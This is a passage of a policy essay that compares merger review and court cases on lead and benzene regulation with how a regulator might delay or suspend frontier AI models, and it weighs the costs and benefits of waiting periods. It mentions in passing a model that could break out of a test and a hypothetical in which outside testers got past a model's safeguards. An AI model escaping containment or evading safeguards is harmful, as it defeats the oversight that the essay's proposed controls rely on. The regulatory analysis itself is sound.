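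The case also shows how waiting changes what an enforcer must prove. In 2012 the Commission could have challenged the purchase under Section 7 by showing a reasonable probability of harm. By 2025 it had to prove a present monopoly in a market that had changed greatly. Each year of waiting also made the evidence about the original purchase less relevant, even though waiting is supposed to produce better evidence.

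The Federal Trade Commission filed its appeal in early 2026. In May it argued that Boasberg should have judged whether Meta had a monopoly as of the date the agency sued (Koenig, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*, 2026). Twenty-eight states and the District of Columbia backed the Commission in the Texas Attorney General's *Brief for Texas*. The Washington Legal Foundation supported Meta, accusing the agency of "regulator's remorse" over a deal it had let through (*WLF Asks D.C. Circuit to Reject FTC's Implausible Antitrust Accusation Against Meta*, 2026). The Commission was still trying to revive the case on 6 October (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026), and there was no sign of a decision by early December.

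If the Commission wins on timing, delay in court will matter less, though a judge would still have to find a remedy for a market that has changed. An AI regulator could face a harder version of this problem, because new competitors can erode a monopoly but a new AI model does not make an old one safer. Suppose the regulator proved in 2030 that a model released in 2027 had been too dangerous to publish. By then criminals might have copies of it and developers might have released several stronger ones, so an order against the original model would accomplish almost nothing.

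### What it costs to hold AI back

Nobody has produced figures like these for AI. Regulators have rarely held a model back, and a company that delays one doesn't know what would have happened without the delay. Some parts of *C* can at least be compared in size.

Paperwork is probably the smallest part of the cost for a large developer. In the early 2010s, a detailed federal merger review cost the companies $15 to $25 million, and a court hearing cost another $10 to $20 million. If the same process for an AI model cost the combined maximum of $45 million, a model that earned $12 billion a year would bring in that much in under a day and a half. The same bill could put a start-up out of business.

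Lost sales are larger. Holding the $12 billion model back for six weeks would cost its developer about $1.4 billion. But much of that is not a loss to society, because many customers would buy a rival's model instead.

When a model is delayed, society loses whatever it would have done in that time that no available model can. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI progress led to treatments that saved 100,000 people a year, postponing it by 126 days would lead to about 35,000 more deaths, and postponing it by three days to about 800. That is a serious loss even though each treatment eventually arrives.

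A delay may also last longer than anyone intends. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a LessWrong post, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a long slump in funding. This would be another form of Easterbrook's lasting false positive. The argument rests on a guess about how investors would behave. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter post. One morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a long pause, but they evidently did not panic over a short one.

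### Whether the time buys safety

Delay is worthwhile only if it averts some of the harm (*a* in the formula). Estimates of how much time different measures would gain appeared within days of Anthropic's announcement on 30 November 2026. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, and Amodei proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days.

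*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model, so its results don't independently confirm Lifland's.

| Measure | What it postpones | Median or estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days (Lifland) |
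| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months (Lifland) |

The six-week delay gains so little time because research continues during it. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the gain, but even a week would be small for a six-week delay. The waits gain more because they apply to each new AI model. Gould and Bostock explain that the gain is still limited because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

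Delaying training can also increase later risk. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, prefers a fixed period of safety tests before a company uses a new model internally. One reason is that delaying training creates an overhang, meaning that better methods accumulate while the company waits. The next training run could then produce a larger jump in ability, which would make precursor tests less useful.

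Postponing dangerous capabilities by three days probably postpones beneficial ones by about as much, so little is lost by a short delay. Suppose a two-year slowdown would avert half the harm, and shorter ones proportionally less. A delay of 126 days would then avert about 9 percent of the harm, and one of three days about 0.2 percent. If the loss from delay shrank in the same proportion, the threshold probability for acting would be the same for every length of delay. If *H* were 99 times the loss from the two-year slowdown, that threshold would be about 2 percent.

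In practice the proportions won't hold. A company that slows down alone loses ground to rivals, who may reach the same capability on their original schedule, so the delay does some harm and prevents little. The 1,386 employees of AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing the whole frontier. Safety work may also need a minimum amount of time, far more than three days.

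A delay also helps only if someone uses the extra time. In September 2026, after an earlier round of temporary slowdowns, the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that companies needed to spend the extra time on serious preventive controls, "which still seem to be missing". A regulator that orders a delay could ask the developer to specify what work it will do in that time, and could shorten the delay if the developer finishes early.

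The largest disagreement is over how much time would be enough. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's view that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk, and conclude that the current proposals would not provide that much time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, nevertheless calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

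## What remedies and court review allow on uncertain evidence

A delay is useful only if someone has the power to order it and courts uphold the order. In the 1950s and 1960s, American merger enforcers mostly sued over deals that companies had already completed. They often won but seldom restored competition, so in 1976 Congress required companies to report large deals and wait before closing them. In the same years, courts were deciding how much evidence other agencies needed before restricting a product that might be dangerous.

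### Victories that changed little

Elzinga (1967), in *The Effectiveness of Relief Decrees in Antimerger Cases*, studied the remedies in 39 merger cases that the government had won or settled. He assessed whether the firm that the buyer had to give up was independent again, whether it could survive, and how long the process had taken. Leaving delay aside, he rated 6 remedies successful, 4 sufficient, 8 deficient and 21 unsuccessful, so 29 of the 39 (74 percent) were deficient or unsuccessful. When he counted delay, he rated more than three quarters of the remedies unsuccessful.

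The main difficulty was physically separating the merged companies. Someone had to decide which plants and brands had belonged to the acquired company and who owned the improvements made since, and then the government had to find a suitable purchaser. Enforcers often settled for orders about how the merged company could sell its products, which Elzinga found ineffective, hard or costly to enforce, and generally protective of the companies in the market. He quoted Justice Robert Jackson's remark about a government that "has won a lawsuit and lost a cause". Two years later, Elzinga (1969) asked in the subtitle of *The Antimerger Law* whether the wins were "Pyrrhic Victories".

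These ratings are one researcher's judgments, and a firm that regains its independence can fail for reasons unrelated to the remedy. But later studies of merger cases from the 1970s reached similar results. Break-ups of companies that had grown into monopolies without merging also have a poor record, with the 1984 division of AT&T as the main exception.

Withdrawing an AI model would meet some of the same obstacles, though this is an inference, since Elzinga wrote only about companies. Copies of published weights are even harder to recover than the parts of a merged firm. The sales orders also suggest that a regulator that reaches a dangerous model too late would be tempted to leave it on the market with rules about who may use it and for what, and would then have to police those rules for years.

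### A month's wait before closing

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 moved the government's decision to a point before the deal closes. According to the FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025*, companies had often completed troubling mergers before officials could study them. Customers suffered while the lawsuits dragged on, and even when the government proved its case, judges often could not unwind the deal. Under the act, review of a large merger has three stages:

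1. Both companies file a notice with the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, and usually may not close for 30 days. The agencies can end the wait early.
2. If one of the agencies wants to know more, it can issue a "second request" for information and documents. The companies then may not close until both have substantially complied and another 30 days have passed.
3. If the agency does nothing, the deal can go ahead. If it objects, it must ask a federal judge for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops the closing until a full trial. When the Commission asks, the judge considers how likely it is to win in the end and weighs the public interest.

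A company that breaks the rules can owe up to $53,088 for each day it does so. In one recent case, an oil company let its buyer take over much of its daily business before the waiting period ended, and the companies involved agreed to pay $5.6 million.

In the year to September 2025, companies reported 2,006 deals. The agencies opened an initial investigation into about 10 percent of those they could examine further and issued second requests in 41 cases, or 2.1 percent. They took action against 18 deals. Five went to litigation, five ended in agreed orders, and the companies restructured four and abandoned four.

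In one of the lawsuits, the waiting period gave the Commission time to challenge Edwards Lifesciences' $945 million purchase of JenaValve before it closed. They were the only two companies with clinical trials under way for a device that treats a potentially fatal heart condition. Much as in the Commission's case against Meta's purchase of Within, the harm would have been in a market that hardly existed yet. This time the judge granted the injunction, and the companies dropped the deal. Clinical trials are much better evidence of future competition than the internal discussions the Commission had relied on against Meta.

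Advance notice does not guarantee a good decision. The Commission reviewed the Instagram purchase before it closed in 2012 and let it through. Many reviews also end in settlements whose terms may not work. The agencies settled close to 40 percent of their challenges in fiscal year 2025, up from around 6 percent the year before (Ciani-Dausch, Belin and Hart, 2026, *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity and Divergence Under Second Trump Administration*). *USA Trends and Developments* (Justus, Dunlop and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 12 settlements under the second Trump administration by July 2026 and reports an official complaint that companies sometimes propose a remedy too late for the government to evaluate it. An AI regulator could face the same problem if a developer announces new safeguards just before a hearing.

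### Notice and hold for a model

No American law requires a developer to notify the government about a particular model and then wait. The table shows what each stage of merger review might become for frontier AI, with the nearest rule or proposal. The middle column is an inference from merger law.

| Merger review | Counterpart for a model | Nearest rule or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before closing | Notice before a large training run, and again before release | The EU's two-week notification; the FRONTIER Act's registration, which covers the company but not the model |
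| 30-day wait | A short hold before release or internal use | Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days |
| Second request | A demand for test records and access to the model, which extends the hold | The European Commission's powers to demand information and evaluate models, with no hold attached |
| Preliminary injunction | A hold while the regulator prepares its case | The FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional suspension, which the Secretary of Commerce could order without a judge |

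The second request may be the most useful part of merger review to copy. The developer holds most of the evidence about a model, and a similar rule would bar it from releasing the model until it had handed that evidence over. A fine for late documents would be a weaker incentive for a company with billions in revenue.

A two-stage wait can also cause less delay on average than a long wait for everyone. Suppose each model waits 30 days, and officials hold some of them for another 120. If they hold 2 percent, about the share of mergers that receive a second request, the average wait is 30 + 0.02 × 120, or about 32 days. If they hold a quarter, it is 60 days. A flat 90-day wait would exceed both averages, yet give officials 60 fewer days to examine the models that worried them most.

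The analogy to mergers is weak on when danger begins. Two companies that have not closed their deal are still competing, so a hold preserves the safe situation. A finished model is already dangerous inside the laboratory if thieves can steal it or if it can break out of a test, and a hold on release alone would leave that risk in place. To preserve the safe situation, the regulator would need notice before training finishes and a hold that covers internal use, which would burden research much more than a hold on release.

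Congress would also have to choose what happens when officials do nothing. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, the merger can go ahead, and the same rule for AI would allow a model's release whenever the regulator lacked the staff to review it. Under a licensing rule, the developer could not release the model until the regulator approved it, so the developer would bear the burden of the regulator's delays. Merger law's default suits a field where officials object to about one deal in a hundred. Whether it suits frontier models depends on how many of them are dangerous, which nobody knows.

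### Lead in gasoline

American health agencies also act before harm occurs, and courts have reviewed those actions on evidence much more like the evidence about AI than antitrust evidence is. The main case on how early an agency may act is *Ethyl Corporation, Petitioner, v. Environmental Protection Agency, Respondent* (1976), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. It was about whether lead additives endangered public health. The four manufacturers that fought it also fought *Du Pont v. FTC*, which was about how they priced the additives.

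The Clean Air Act of 1970 let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". About 90 percent of American gasoline contained lead at the time, and cars produced about 90 percent of the lead in the air. Everybody agreed that lead was toxic in high concentrations. But an average adult also absorbed 20 to 30 micrograms a day into the blood from food, and some children swallowed flakes of old paint. Nobody could tell where the lead in a person's blood had come from, so nobody could prove that car exhaust alone had poisoned anyone.

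The EPA began work on the rule in January 1971. Two years later it concluded that it could not identify the exact amount of lead in the air that endangers health, and decided to assess how much airborne lead added to people's total exposure. It published three reviews of the science, and the last discussed studies on both sides. In November 1973 it found "a significant risk of harm" to people in cities, especially children, and ordered refiners to cut lead over five years to an average of half a gram per gallon.

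The manufacturers argued that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm, and that the agency had to judge exhaust on its own rather than together with other sources. A three-judge panel set the rule aside by two votes to one, but the full court reheard the case and upheld the rule by five to four. Environmental Law Reporter's *Precautionary Controls* (1976) notes the close vote and the judges' deep disagreement.

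Judge Skelly Wright wrote for the majority that a hurricane can endanger a town that escapes undamaged. A law against endangering people therefore allows action before anyone is hurt. He also accepted the cumulative approach, since that was the only way to measure the effect of any one source. The agency had to find a significant risk with "a rational basis in the evidence", but it did not have to settle the scientific dispute.

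Wright's acceptance of cumulative evidence could help a regulator faced with a series of models that each make attacks slightly easier. But the same act also protected manufacturers by requiring the EPA, before banning an additive outright, to find that its likely replacement would not be as dangerous or worse. An AI law could copy this safeguard, and the regulator would then have to consider which model criminals would use instead.

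### Benzene and significant risk

Four years later the Supreme Court was stricter with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Benzene, an industrial chemical, causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 OSHA cut the legal limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It reasoned that no level of a cancer-causing substance is known to be safe, so the limit should be as low as employers could feasibly achieve.

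The Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new benzene limit in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dep't, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst* (1980), the Court found the evidence of harm at 10 parts per million sketchy, though good enough to support the old limit. OSHA had strong evidence about heavy exposure but relied on an assumption about lower exposure.

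Justice John Paul Stevens, in the lead opinion, wrote that OSHA first had to show that workers more likely than not faced a "significant risk" to their health that a stricter limit could reduce. The risk itself could be small, however. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is plainly not significant, he wrote, but a reasonable person might act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from breathing gasoline vapour. OSHA did not need scientific certainty, and could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

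This is close to the test the Mercatus Center's analysis found in merger law, where the government must prove by the ordinary standard of proof that a danger exists, even if the harm is less likely than not. It would also stop an AI regulator from acting on a guess that harm has a one-in-ten-million chance of occurring.

Stevens wrote for a plurality. Potter Stewart, who had complained of "bare conjecture" in *Von's*, joined Stevens's opinion in full, and Lewis Powell joined most of it, but not the passage on the burden of proof. William Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote because he thought Congress had unconstitutionally left the agency to choose how much safety to require. William Brennan and Byron White, who had voted with the government in the merger cases of the 1960s, both dissented. OSHA still follows Stevens's test and treats a risk of one in a thousand as a rough guide to what is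 significant.

Both the *Ethyl* and Benzene courts accepted uncertain evidence. Their results differed largely because the EPA had made a finding about the danger people actually faced and OSHA had not. Later evidence supported both agencies. Surveys found that Americans' blood lead levels fell as refiners used less lead, and in 1987 OSHA adopted the 1 part per million benzene limit again, this time with an estimate of the risk. The Supreme Court's demand for a finding of risk gave the benzene rule a better foundation, but workers waited about seven more years for the limit.

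### What changed in 2024 and 2026

Wright's court gave "great deference" to the EPA's reading of "will endanger". An agency can no longer expect that, because in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. The decision ended a forty-year-old rule that judges must accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges still defer to an agency on facts, and Congress can still expressly give it discretion.

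*Ethyl* would probably be decided the same way today, because Wright also thought the EPA's reading was correct. In 1977 Congress made the point explicit by rewriting the provision to cover pollution that, in the agency's judgment, "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" the public. That wording establishes who decides and how early they can act. An AI statute without similar language would leave both questions to a judge.

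In 2025 the Commission introduced a longer merger notification form because it considered the old one, nearly 50 years old, inadequate for modern deals. A federal court in Texas struck down the new form on 12 February 2026, and the Commission has appealed. By the Commission's estimate, the form more than tripled the time and expense of filing, and the judge found that the Commission had not shown the extra information was "necessary and appropriate", according to National Law Review's *District Court Vacates Rule Substantially Revising HSR Premerger Notification Form* (2026). The judge also held that the Commission had exceeded its authority, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *U.S. District Court Vacates FTC’s 2024 HSR Filing Rule* (2026). The FRONTIER Act leaves most of the content of incident reports to later regulations, so rules that require more from developers could face the same objections.

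The Supreme Court has also given the president more control over the regulators. President Trump dismissed Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, the commissioner who wrote with Lande and Newman about Section 7's neglected second clause, and she sued. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled six to three that the president may remove the Commission's members without cause. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, who must be able to dismiss those who exercise it. Roberts treated the Federal Reserve differently, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

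Congress therefore probably cannot give the power to suspend AI models to a commission whose members the president cannot dismiss. This hardly affects the FRONTIER Act, since presidents could always remove a Secretary of Commerce. A president who wanted a model stopped could get an order quickly, but one who favoured its developer could prevent an order however strong the evidence was. This is a reason to prefer merger law's arrangement, in which the agency has to persuade a judge before it can hold up a merger for long. The drawback is delay, because even an urgent hearing takes days or weeks.

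Developers could also object that a restriction violates freedom of speech. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *Mapping AI Policy* that federal courts blocked election deepfake laws in California and Hawaii because the laws were broad enough to deter parody and satire. A developer barred from publishing its model's weights might argue that the weights are speech too. An order based on a model's proven ability to break into networks would be easier to defend than one based on what the model might write.

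### A suspension order in court

Suppose the Secretary of Commerce suspends a model under a law like the FRONTIER Act. With its safeguards switched off, the model broke into 16 of 20 simulated networks. Outside testers got past the safeguards twice in three weeks but did not complete an attack. The developer challenges the final order in court. No court has decided such a case, so the analysis below is a prediction based on older cases.

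The judge would begin with the words "imminent catastrophic risk". *Ethyl* would help the Secretary argue that they cover a present risk of an attack some years away, because the court in that case let an agency act on a risk before any injury. But the Clean Air Act provision in *Ethyl* did not include the word "imminent", and after *Loper Bright* the judge owes the Secretary's reading no deference. If the judge decides that the disaster itself must be close, this order fails even if every test result is sound.

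If the order survives that question, the court would turn to the evidence. Under *Ethyl* the Secretary would have a fair chance, since the tests give the finding a rational basis and the developer's own reassuring tests would not defeat it. The Benzene case would be harder to satisfy. A test with the safeguards off resembles OSHA's evidence on heavy exposure, because customers will not encounter those conditions. The two successes against the safeguards are the only evidence about the model as people would use it, and neither led to a complete attack. An order based only on the model's training compute would almost certainly fail, because it would replace a finding with an assumption, as OSHA did.

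Like the test in the Meta case, Stevens's test is weak when the danger depends on several uncertain steps. If criminals had a 40 percent chance of defeating the safeguards, a judge who applied the test strictly would reject the order, however likely a catastrophe would be once they succeeded. Congress could avoid this by telling judges to consider the overall chance of harm.

Stevens's figure of one in a thousand doesn't transfer directly either. If 10,000 workers each face that risk, about ten will die, and the agency can later check its estimate against the number of deaths. A single disaster with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening most likely won't happen, so nobody could learn from the outcome whether the estimate was right.

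Time is the Secretary's largest difficulty. The EPA took 34 months to move from its first notice to a final rule, then had to defend its record in court for another two years. The Secretary would have 45 days before the provisional order lapsed. The bill requires only "adequate evidence" at that stage, which in federal contracting means enough to support a reasonable belief. A judge might accept a thin record for a short emergency order, but renewals would be harder to defend with the same few tests. The government would therefore need to gather most of its evidence before the emergency, through routine testing of each new model and studies of how well test scores predict real attacks.

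A final order lasts 90 days and an ordinary appeal takes far longer, so the order could expire before any court ruled on it. The case would therefore turn on the developer's request to lift the suspension while the appeal continued. A judge would have to rule on that request within days, using whatever evidence the Secretary had when the order went out. Early rulings are similarly decisive in merger cases, since companies that lose at the preliminary stage, as Edwards did, usually give up before trial.
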